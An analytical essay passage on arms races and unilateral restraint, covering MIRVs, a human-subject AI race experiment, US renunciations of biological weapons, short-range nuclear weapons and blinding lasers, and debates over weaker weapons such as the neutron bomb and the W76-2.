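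Each side could use its land-based missiles to attack the other's, so each had more reason to watch how many the other had. Putting several warheads on each missile made this problem much worse.

### Several warheads on one missile

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The essay collection *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016) argues that no technical advance did more than MIRVs to enlarge the superpowers' arsenals during the Cold War.

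Putting more warheads on each missile can turn a first strike from self-defeating to tempting, even if neither side builds more missiles. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while the victim still has 500 missiles. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333.

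By the mid-1960s, stabilising the nuclear arms race had briefly seemed possible. Brendan Green and Austin Long, writing in the volume edited by Krepon and colleagues, explain why the United States went ahead with MIRVs and warheads able to destroy hardened targets such as silos. Successive administrations thought restraint would weaken American security and unsettle allies. They feared that without MIRVs the balance would appear to tilt towards Moscow, which might then use its nuclear forces to coerce others. They also saw military uses for these weapons, including limited nuclear strikes and reducing the damage the Soviet Union could do in a war.

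The United States led in developing MIRVs, and the Soviet Union followed. In the same volume, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin list the desire for parity with the United States as the first Soviet motive. Soviet leaders also saw that the United States meant to keep its technical edge and was interested in targeting Soviet forces. Soviet missiles had greater throw weight, meaning they could carry heavier loads, and the Soviet Union used this advantage to invest heavily in MIRVs and in targeting American forces. The technology that the United States had pioneered thus came to threaten its own land-based missiles. American submarines could still retaliate, but the country had lost some of the safety that MIRVs were supposed to provide.

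Attempts to limit MIRVs in the late 1960s and early 1970s failed. Negotiators did not begin to reverse the effects until the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991. Arbatov and Dvorkin believe early limits would have made the rivalry far less intense and dangerous.

This is good evidence that American choices affected what the Soviet Union built, since a state that wants parity builds what its rival has. The evidence is weaker that the Soviet Union would have stopped if the United States had held back. Soviet missiles might have kept growing in number and size, as American officials feared, and Soviet engineers might have developed MIRVs later without an American example. Arbatov and Dvorkin's claim is about early limits, which would have bound both sides, so it doesn't show what American restraint alone would have achieved.

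Not every country responds quickly to a rival's new weapon. China put multiple warheads on its DF-5B missile decades after the superpowers had put them on theirs, according to reports from 2015. Jeffrey Lewis, also in the volume by Krepon and colleagues, attributes the move more to a wish to show technical mastery than to a plan to attack enemy missiles.

### The case against action and reaction

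By the 1970s, the standard explanation of the arms race among many American critics was that the United States overestimated future Soviet forces, planned for something even worse, and discovered the mistake only after committing itself to more weapons. The missile gap seemed to be the model case. In *Rivals, but No "Race"*, Wohlstetter (1974) argued that this explanation had become popular just as the facts began to contradict it.

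He and his colleagues checked 51 predictions that two Defense Secretaries had given Congress about future Soviet deployments. The Soviet Union eventually deployed more than the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases, and more than the high end in 42. The actual increase in missiles was on average at least double what the Secretaries had expected.

Wohlstetter also denied that a government must respond to what it expects its rival to do. Robert McNamara, as Defense Secretary, had cited the growth of Soviet missile forces as his reason for not building a thick missile defence around American cities. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on defences against bombers partly because it underestimated Soviet rockets, which early studies did not expect to matter before the late 1960s. A government might even build more because it expects its rival not to. Wohlstetter suggested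 that the Soviet Union may have passed the American number of missiles partly because it expected that the United States would not bother to restore its lead.

Wohlstetter also denied that the United States was racing at all. He wrote that, on the main measures, its strategic budgets and forces had trended downwards since the mid-1950s. Some of those measures need careful interpretation, because total explosive power can fall while a country replaces large warheads with a greater number of smaller ones. Wohlstetter himself noted that two small warheads can hit widely separated targets, which one large warhead cannot do.

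The 51 predictions are strong evidence against the idea that Americans always exaggerated. They are weaker evidence than 51 unrelated forecasts would be, because the Secretaries made predictions year after year about overlapping Soviet programmes, so one misjudgement could produce many misses. The predictions also don't show why the Soviet Union built so much. Its leaders would have exceeded the forecasts whether they were determined to expand regardless of what the Americans did or were hurrying to catch up with an American lead.

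More recent critics focus on restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, looked for cases in which American inaction had led to inaction by a rival and reported finding virtually no evidence of it (NIPP 2021). In a separate publication, it claimed that American inaction had sometimes spurred opponents to build more, and that American programmes since the 1960s had been reactions to others' programmes and policies (NIPP 2021).

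If the last claim is true, a Soviet official could not correctly have used the second premise, that the Americans would build anyway, because they were building in response to the Soviets. NIPP is therefore disputing only which side did the provoking, not whether arms programmes provoke one another.

A rival who builds when we abstain might still build more if we join. Suppose he would deploy 300 missiles if we held back and 600 if we built. If we held back, observers would see 300 new missiles and might conclude that restraint had failed, though it had prevented another 300.

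A different objection is that neither side pays much attention to the other. Wohlstetter quoted Congressman Les Aspin, who said the Defense Department's real competition was between the Army and the Navy. If both countries build mainly because their armed services compete for money, each could abstain without affecting the other much. Wohlstetter accepted that bureaucracies matter, but pointed out that some officials are paid to cut budgets and that large organisations resist new ideas at least as often as they pursue them.

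### An experimental race

Experimenters can put many people in the same race and see how they respond to one another, though they can't rerun the Cold War without American MIRVs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Pairs of players acted as companies competing for technological supremacy.

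In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

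Choosing Unsafe put players at risk of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race, but only if they won or tied. The risk rose the more often they chose Unsafe. For a player who always did, it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. The next table shows a player's approximate expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

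| Choices in every round | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against a Safe opponent | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe opponent | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher risks, two players who always chose Safe would do much better than two who always chose Unsafe. But the rules also strongly rewarded a narrow lead. A player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize. Even in the most dangerous version, that player's setback risk would be only 10 per cent and their expected earnings about 99 units.

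Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both versions. Players' willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice among gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. In the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

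The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants in their main analysis and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.3 times as high. The model they had originally planned to use allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe. In that model, the odds were about a third higher, and the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

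The evidence that falling behind made players less careful is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another that left out players' first choices. The pattern also depended on what the player had done in the previous round.

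All this gives some support to the idea that rivals match each other's risks. But Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results are associations, since each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment provides no comparison between racing and having no rival.

States differ from these players in ways that could change the result in either direction. The players were anonymous, had a few pounds at stake and could not negotiate. After every round they saw exactly what their opponent had done, whereas governments often have to guess. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. If one player's recklessness could have ruined both, as with a technology whose risks are shared, matching an Unsafe opponent might have looked much less attractive.

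### From arms races to war

Other researchers have studied whether arms races lead to war. Their work is less relevant to how likely the rival is to build than to the harm of shared possession, which is higher if racing itself makes war more likely. They have tested the spiral and deterrence accounts on large collections of disputes between states, with mixed findings. They disagree about how to measure an arms race and how to design the tests.

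Even a strong link between arms races and wars would not show that the races cause the wars, because hostile states are more likely both to race and to fight. In a hypothetical set of disputes, bitter enemies go to war half the time and milder rivals 5 per cent of the time, whether or not they have been racing. If bitter enemies race more often, disputes with an arms race will end in war more often, even though racing has no effect.

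| Invented disputes | Number | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter enemies, racing | 30 | 15 |
| Bitter enemies, not racing | 10 | 5 |
| Milder rivals, racing | 20 | 1 |
| Milder rivals, not racing | 40 | 2 |

In this example, 16 of the 50 disputes with an arms race end in war (32 per cent), compared with 7 of the 50 without one (14 per cent). Racing appears to more than double the risk, even though it has no effect here. Comparing equally hostile pairs would remove this apparent effect, but hostility is hard to measure, and an arms race may itself increase it.

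Studies that begin with disputes can also miss cases where deterrence worked, because when a state arms and its rival decides not to start a quarrel, there is no dispute to count.

Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, judges a build-up by whether it is the state's best way to protect itself, given the situation it faces. If it is, arming is the right policy even though it might provoke a war, since the alternatives are worse. If the build-up suits the situation badly, it reduces the state's own security and makes war unnecessarily likely. Because this test judges a policy by what it does for the state that adopts it, a build-up could pass and still do more harm than good to the world as a whole.

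The race before the Second World War shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of arming. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes how Chamberlain hoped that settling Germany's grievances at Munich in September 1938 would halt the race. Instead, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others armed faster. By 1939 Hitler accepted that he would fall further behind if he waited, because his rivals had more resources to turn into weapons, so he decided to risk a general war. The race gave him a reason to act sooner on ambitions he already had.

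## What happened when states declined to build

Cases in which a state gave up a weapon it could have kept show how rivals respond to restraint. Between 1969 and 1995, the United States gave up biological weapons, most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and lasers designed to blind soldiers. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological programme but responded in kind to the nuclear withdrawals within nine days. China eventually accepted the ban on blinding lasers.

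When a state abstains while its rival builds, whether abstaining left it worse off depends on what would have happened if it had kept the weapon too. The state is worse off than if both had abstained, but that doesn't show that abstaining was a mistake, because it could not choose for its rival.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. A few months later he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

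Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were much use. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons might also become cheap enough for countries that could never afford a nuclear arsenal. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that the United States had nothing to gain by pioneering a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people, since a state that is already strong does better if killing on that scale stays expensive.

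This reasoning did not depend on Soviet restraint, because if American research improved the weapons and made them better known, it would help other countries either way. According to Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American work did help the Soviet programme. Soviet scientists learned about spreading germs as a fine mist from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime programme. They apparently also copied details of American bomblets from reports that the Defense Department had carelessly published. Almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969.

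Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, and the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspection. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, along with a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation.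 *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the full scale of the programme became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

### Why the Soviet Union expanded

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. By the late 1960s it was doing so badly that, according to one of its scientists, the military command considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016) explains how two men helped to revive it in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*.

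Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up. It had fallen far behind because the state had suppressed genetics for decades in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal, though former weapons scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov had been the biological weapons programme's most influential backer. Genetic engineering also gave General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, an answer to colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

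Soviet planners also had possible uses for biological weapons that did not depend on the United States having them, so Nixon's announcement did not remove these motives. Former weapons scientists said that one target was China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969 and whose population was far larger. Another possible use was to spread smallpox or plague among Americans who had survived a nuclear war, so that the United States would not recover faster than the Soviet Union.

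American behaviour still mattered to Soviet advocates of biological weapons. In August 1967, a top-secret Soviet decree reviewed what officials saw as a large and successful American programme in chemical and biological warfare, and ordered corresponding Soviet preparations. Ovchinnikov could later argue that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make new germs. This was plausible because the United States led in biology, and closing its weapons laboratories had not reduced that lead.

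Many Soviet officials also seem not to have believed Nixon. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister and three colleagues visited a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research laboratory, and the minister complained that the visit had been superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Smirnov probably argued that the work had simply moved to companies and universities. That claim would have been hard to disprove, because a laboratory that alters bacteria for medicine can look much like one that alters them for war.

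The KGB briefings are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, because they were meant to motivate staff. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had dismantled their programme, but may not have told the people who decided on weapons. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects. Senior officers could therefore have sincerely believed that the American programme continued, while advocates of the Soviet programme held the same false belief because it was convenient.

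American intelligence made the false belief more credible. Since 1965, the FBI and the US Army had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

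In their earlier history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" and said it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They also contended that the Soviet Union appears to have increased its anthrax production because it falsely believed the United States was doing so, as Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports. The dates fit, because the messages reached Moscow while Soviet officials were considering the expansion. Leitenberg found no mention of the deception in Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, but this is little evidence against the claim because the earliest of those documents dates from about fifteen years after the decision.

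The records of the decision remain closed, so every account relies on inference. Institutional momentum is the best-supported explanation, because the Soviet programme was much older than the American one and its advocates had their own reasons to expand it. Disbelief probably made their case easier to win, and the deception may have strengthened that disbelief. *Are you really in a race?* holds that Soviet leaders assumed the United States would cheat on the convention. If so, they were anticipating the cheating, since they approved the expansion before anyone had signed.

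The case therefore doesn't show how the Soviet Union would have responded if it had believed the renunciation. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may even have helped the Soviet officers who thought biological weapons were useless, though they lost the argument.

### Did the United States lose by abstaining?

The Soviet biological weapons programme weaponised smallpox, plague and the Marburg virus. Zilinskas believes that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack with these weapons. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could reach Europe and the American forces there, but not the continental United States, apart from Alaska.

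However, anyone arguing that abstaining left the United States worse off has to explain how biological weapons would have helped it. They would not have protected anyone from Soviet germs. Vaccines, masks and early detection might have, and Nixon had kept defensive research. American biological weapons also seem unlikely to have deterred a Soviet attack if Soviet leaders were already willing to risk nuclear retaliation.

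Even if the Soviet Union would have built biological weapons regardless of what the United States did, it could easily have been worse for both countries to have them than for the Soviet Union alone to. A second arsenal would have meant more laboratories from which pathogens could escape, as anthrax did in 1979 from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. It would also have meant more research for other countries to copy.

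The main danger of not building biological weapons was probably false confidence. Western governments had a treaty without inspections and did not know how much they needed to defend against. They could have reduced this danger with better intelligence and stronger defences, without building the weapons themselves.

Nixon's strategy of keeping biological weapons away from weaker states had mixed results. More than 180 countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but Iraq, which had signed it, and South Africa, which had ratified it, both ran secret programmes in the 1980s. Nobody knows how many other states would have started programmes if the United States had continued to show that the weapons were worth having.

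### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991, hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across its republics. American officials worried about who would control them. A treaty would have taken too long, because the one the superpowers had just signed on long-range weapons came nine years after talks began.

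On 27 September 1991, without a treaty, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, take its long-range bombers off alert, and cancel several new missile programmes. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not make the American withdrawals depend on its answer.

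Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He promised to destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles. He also promised to take short-range nuclear weapons off ships and submarines, stand down bombers, and stop nuclear tests for a year. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, confirmed these pledges and added to them. By May, Russia had moved all the short-range nuclear weapons in the other former Soviet republics to its own territory.

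The American pledges affected roughly 2,000 ground-launched weapons and about 500 at sea. The Soviet figure was much larger but less certain. Outside estimates of the whole Soviet stock of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to more than 21,000. Estimates of the Russian stock in the 2020s are usually between 1,000 and 2,000. Even without the pledges, Russia would have retired some of the Soviet weapons because they were old.

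Neither side let the other inspect the destruction, and the pledges were not legally binding. In 2004 an American official complained publicly that Russia had not fully kept its promises on weapons for its ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the pledges had been acts of goodwill, not obligations. Estimates of the original stock also vary too widely to say exactly how much Russia destroyed.

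Both governments reciprocated the concessions that suited them. Bush had also proposed eliminating all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but these were the core of the Soviet force, and Gorbachev did not agree. The United States kept testing nuclear weapons after Gorbachev paused Soviet tests, and stopped in September 1992 because Congress required it to. Bush did make concessions on nuclear weapons at sea, which Soviet leaders had sought for years and Washington had previously refused.

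Gorbachev's reply is still hard to reconcile with the National Institute for Public Policy's claim that there is virtually no evidence of American restraint leading to restraint by a rival. The Soviet Union's collapse and its need to secure its weapons probably explain why Gorbachev was willing to give some up, but they don't explain why he announced such similar steps eight days after Bush. The American offer made it easier for him to overrule generals who would have objected to giving up weapons for nothing.

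Critics point out that Russia now has far more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States, but without the 1991 pledges it might have kept many more, and some might have remained in other former Soviet republics. The United States also gave up little that it still needed. Its short-range weapons in West Germany were there to stop an invading army, and that threat ended when Germany reunified and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, dissolved. No treaty bound the United States, so it could change course later. It had begun deploying a lower-yield submarine warhead by early 2020 and has since started work on a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile.

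### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, several countries were working on lasers that could damage eyes from a distance. American projects included Stingray, mounted on an armoured vehicle, and the Laser Countermeasure System, which a soldier could fix to a rifle. Their developers meant them to find and disable enemy sights and sensors, but the beams could also blind a person looking through those sights. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser, the ZM-87, at international arms fairs. Its sales literature listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the main uses.

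The International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for years for a ban on blinding laser weapons, which the United States at first opposed. In September 1995 the Pentagon changed its policy and prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The following month the army cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System, and countries meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against such weapons.

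The United States had good reasons of its own to agree. Its soldiers relied heavily on optical sights, which concentrate a laser beam on the eye, and the ZM-87 suggested that other armies would soon be able to buy cheap lasers. As with biological weapons, an American lead would have been hard to keep and might have helped normalize the weapon.

The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It doesn't ban developing or owning them, and it provides for no inspections. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, damage sensors or dazzle people temporarily. China accepted the protocol in 1998 and reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 around 2000. The United States did not ratify it until 2009 but kept its 1995 policy in the meantime.

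Both countries later developed dazzlers, lasers meant to impair vision only temporarily. American troops used them at checkpoints in Iraq. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing lasers at American aircraft and causing minor eye injuries to two airmen, which China denied. The ban has held in that no army is known to have fielded permanently blinding lasers on a large scale. But this case is weaker evidence than the 1991 withdrawals that one state's restraint caused another's, because the United States changed its policy only weeks before the protocol, when many governments were already negotiating.

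### When rivals return restraint

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could the rival check?** | Could visit closed sites, but not rule out hidden work | Could see some withdrawals, but not the destruction | Could see use in war, but not development |
| **Value to the United States** | Low, given its nuclear weapons | Low after the Warsaw Pact dissolved | Modest, and other lasers remained legal |
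| **Value to the rival** | High in the eyes of the programme's backers | Falling, and the weapons were hard to secure | Apparently modest |
| **Cost of being cheated** | Limited by nuclear deterrence and defensive research | Low, and the United States could reverse course | Low |
| **Political relations** | Improving, but still hostile | Unusually good | Mixed |
| **Did the rival hold back?** | No, it expanded | Largely, with gaps | Largely, within a narrow ban |
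| **Was the United States worse off for abstaining?** | Probably not | Probably not | No sign of it |

None of the three agreements included inspections, so rivals can reciprocate restraint without inspecting each other. Inspections would have helped most with biological weapons, because Soviet officials could claim that the Americans had hidden their programme, and the Soviet Union had in fact hidden its own.

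Good political relations are not enough to stop a rival from building weapons. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while its relations with the United States were improving. Zilinskas quotes Brezhnev as telling the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, in 1971 that the country needed Western credits and technology for a while but would continue its massive military programmes.

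Gorbachev's conduct twenty years later is a closer comparison because it involves the same leader at nearly the same time. He offered deep nuclear cuts in October 1991, but he had not agreed to close the biological programme. By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and officials pressed him or his foreign minister to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied that it existed. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, has posted a memo about biological weapons that a Politburo member sent him on 15 May 1990.

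Secrecy made the Soviet biological weapons programme harder to end as well as harder to detect. Gorbachev could present the nuclear withdrawals as a matching concession because everyone knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. To give up the biological programme openly, he would have had to admit that the country had been breaking a treaty for more than fifteen years. He would also have had to confront the officials who ran the programme, at a time when his power was weak.

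An offer of restraint is most likely to succeed when the rival already wants to give up the weapon, so the weapon's value to the rival probably matters more than its value to the state that abstains. Nixon gave up biological weapons because they were of little use to a country with America's advantages, but Soviet scientists and generals saw them as a way to revive their field and gain an edge over the United States and China. By 1991, however, both superpowers had reasons to get rid of short-range nuclear weapons.

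Three cases can't establish a general rule, and these were not a random sample. States are most willing to hold back first when a rival's cheating would do them little harm, as it would have in all three. The American record is therefore weaker evidence about weapons that might give a rival a decisive advantage, as many Americans feared a German atomic bomb or a Soviet hydrogen bomb would. For such weapons, a state would need stronger evidence that its rival would hold back, or a way to survive if the rival did not.

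## Building a weaker or a stronger version

A weaker version of a weapon may be enough to deter a rival while alarming it less. In 1949, for example, some American opponents of the hydrogen bomb thought large fission bombs would be enough.

### Ways of being weaker

A weaker weapon may have a lower yield (explosive power), a shorter range, less speed or less autonomy. It may also be built in smaller numbers or be usable only for defence. Each of these limits can create its own danger.

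| Weaker in | Example | Possible danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | A small nuclear warhead instead of a large one | Leaders may be readier to use it |
| **Range** | Nuclear artillery instead of long-range missiles | An advancing army may overrun it, so commanders may want to fire it early |
| **Numbers** | Ten missiles instead of a thousand | The rival may hope to destroy them all in a first strike |
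| **Speed** | Bombers instead of missiles | Bombers on the ground are easy targets, so a nervous government may send them off early |
| **Autonomy** | A weapon that needs a person's approval before each attack | It may lose to a faster weapon, which tempts its owner to remove the person |
| **Use** | Interceptors that can only shoot down missiles | A state that feels protected may be readier to attack |

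A weapon can also be weaker by one measure and stronger by another. The American W76-2 warhead has a yield of about 5 kilotons, compared with 90 kilotons for another warhead that the same submarines carry. But because it travels by ballistic missile, it arrives sooner and is harder to stop than the low-yield bombs that American aircraft already carried.

A less destructive weapon is safer overall only if its owner isn't much more likely to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a powerful weapon would do 1,000 units of harm and its owner has a 1 per cent chance of using it, so the expected harm is 10 units. A weapon that does 100 units of harm is just as dangerous if its owner is ten times as likely to use it. Now suppose that half the time the rival responds to the weaker weapon with full force, raising the total harm to 1,000 units. Each use then does 550 units of harm on average,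 and the weaker weapon is more dangerous if the chance of its use exceeds about 1.8 per cent.

### Is weaker enough?

People who favour a weaker version argue that deterrence needs only enough force to make an attacker lose more than it gains. A state that stops there gives its rival less reason to respond, and an accident with a smaller weapon does less damage.

Opponents reply that a rival may not fear a weapon much weaker than its own, and that leaders may be tempted to use a weapon that seems tolerable. They also see the weaker version as a step towards the stronger one, because the engineers and factories that produce it make the stronger one easier to build.

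The argument for building a weaker weapon is most convincing when a state builds it instead of a stronger one. A state that builds both still risks provoking its rival with the stronger weapon, and may also be tempted to use the weaker one.

The invented example used earlier can include this option. Full joining there had an expected harm of 38 against a rival who was 90 per cent likely to build. Suppose that a weaker version leads to a harm of 60 if the rival also builds, since we are then less able to deter him, and 10 if he doesn't. If his chance of building is *q*, the expected harm is

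60*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 50*q*,

which is less than 38 only if *q* is below 0.56. The weaker version therefore has to bring the rival's chance of building down from 90 per cent to less than 56.

The next table compares the weaker version with abstaining and with full joining for several patterns of response.

| Rival's chance of building if we abstain / build the weaker version / join fully | Harm of abstaining | Harm of the weaker version | Harm of joining fully |
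|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 90 | 55 | 38 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 38 |
| 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 30 | 25 | 26 |
| 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.9 | 20 | 35 | 38 |

With these figures, someone sure that the rival will build anyway should prefer full joining to the weaker version. But the figure of 60 assumes that a weaker weapon deters less well. If it deterred just as well, the harm of shared possession might be 40, as it is with full joining. The weaker version would then have an expected harm of 37 even against a rival who was 90 per cent likely to build, slightly less than full joining. The choice therefore depends heavily on how well weaker weapons deter, which people have debated most thoroughly for low-yield nuclear weapons.

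### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen warhead designed to give off more radiation and less blast than an ordinary nuclear warhead. The public learned of it on 6 June 1977, when Walter Pincus reported in the Washington Post that he had found it in a government budget (van Dijk, *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis*, 2015). NATO governments had discussed the weapon the year before, and the American secretary of state reported that none had objected.

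NATO planners wanted the neutron bomb because the Warsaw Pact had more tanks. The bomb's radiation would disable tank crews while doing less damage than other nuclear weapons to the crowded towns of central Europe. Its supporters thought this would make NATO's threat to defend itself with nuclear weapons more credible. In January 1978 the head of the Dutch defence staff told his new minister that battlefield nuclear weapons could deter an attack only if they were ready for effective military use.

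Critics, however, argued that because the neutron bomb was so controllable, it invited early use against a conventional attack, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense*. Kaplan (1978), in *Enhanced-Radiation Weapons*, doubted that it would be much use and warned that it could lead to an all-out nuclear exchange. American officials assured Dutch diplomats that the bomb would not lower the threshold for nuclear war, because only the president could order its use. That assurance leaves open whether a president would find it easier to order the use of a neutron bomb than of another nuclear weapon.

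Much of the public argument over the neutron bomb was moral. Opponents called it a weapon that killed people and spared buildings, and the West German politician Egon Bahr called it "a symbol of the perversion of thought." The Dutch defence minister resigned over it in March 1978, and 50,000 people protested in Amsterdam.

President Jimmy Carter didn't want to produce the neutron weapon unless European allies agreed to take it. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, would take it only if another ally did too. In early 1978 the allies nearly agreed on a plan under which the United States would build neutron weapons but would not deploy them if the Soviet Union gave up its new SS-20 missile. But on 7 April, in his *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (1978), Carter deferred production and said that Soviet restraint would influence his final decision. He also ordered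 new warheads for the Lance missile and the 8-inch gun that could accept the neutron components later.

Historians disagree about Carter's reasons. Van Dijk cites generally weak political support and Carter's own reluctance. Viola, in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, argues that Carter thought the political damage outweighed the military benefits, and disputes that moral qualms or European resistance explain the decision. On either account, the decision is little evidence of whether the weapon would have made nuclear war more likely.

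The Soviet news agency dismissed the deferral as an attempt to win Europeans over to later deployment, as the Press reported in *Moscow* (1978). In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced that it had begun to assemble neutron weapons, which it stored in the United States. CISAC's *China and the Neutron Bomb* reports that France had also tested one, and that the Soviet Union claimed to have tested one but never to have started production. China became interested in 1977, the year of the American controversy, and tested a device in 1988. *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015) found no evidence that China had deployed the weapon.

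Carter's deferral didn't stop other countries from developing neutron weapons. The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe even though NATO had no neutron weapons there, which is some evidence that NATO didn't need them. But Soviet leaders may never have intended to invade, and NATO had thousands of other nuclear weapons to deter them.

### The W76-2

Forty years later, American officials made a similar case for the W76-2, a low-yield warhead for the Trident missile. The Trump administration first announced it in February 2018 in its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. The first submarine to carry it sailed in the last weeks of 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Deploys New Low-Yield Nuclear Submarine Warhead*. The federation estimated that the warhead yielded about five kilotons, that the United States had built around 50, and that each submarine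 would carry it on one or two of its 20 missiles.

Officials worried that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon to avoid losing a regional war, expecting the United States to back down because its prompt weapons were too destructive to use in reply. John Rood, a senior Pentagon official, said in February 2020 that the new warhead showed adversaries that "there is no advantage to limited nuclear employment", as Bugos (2020) reports in *U.S. Deploys Low-Yield Nuclear Warhead*. On this argument, Russia would be less likely to use a small nuclear weapon if it believed the United States would be more willing to reply with one, so the United States would be less likely to need the new warhead.

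The Federation of American Scientists objected to the W76-2 partly because, by its estimate, the United States already had about 1,000 nuclear weapons with low-yield settings, including bombs and cruise missiles. Supporters answered that Russian air defences might stop the aircraft carrying those weapons. Their case therefore depends more on speed and reliability than on yield.

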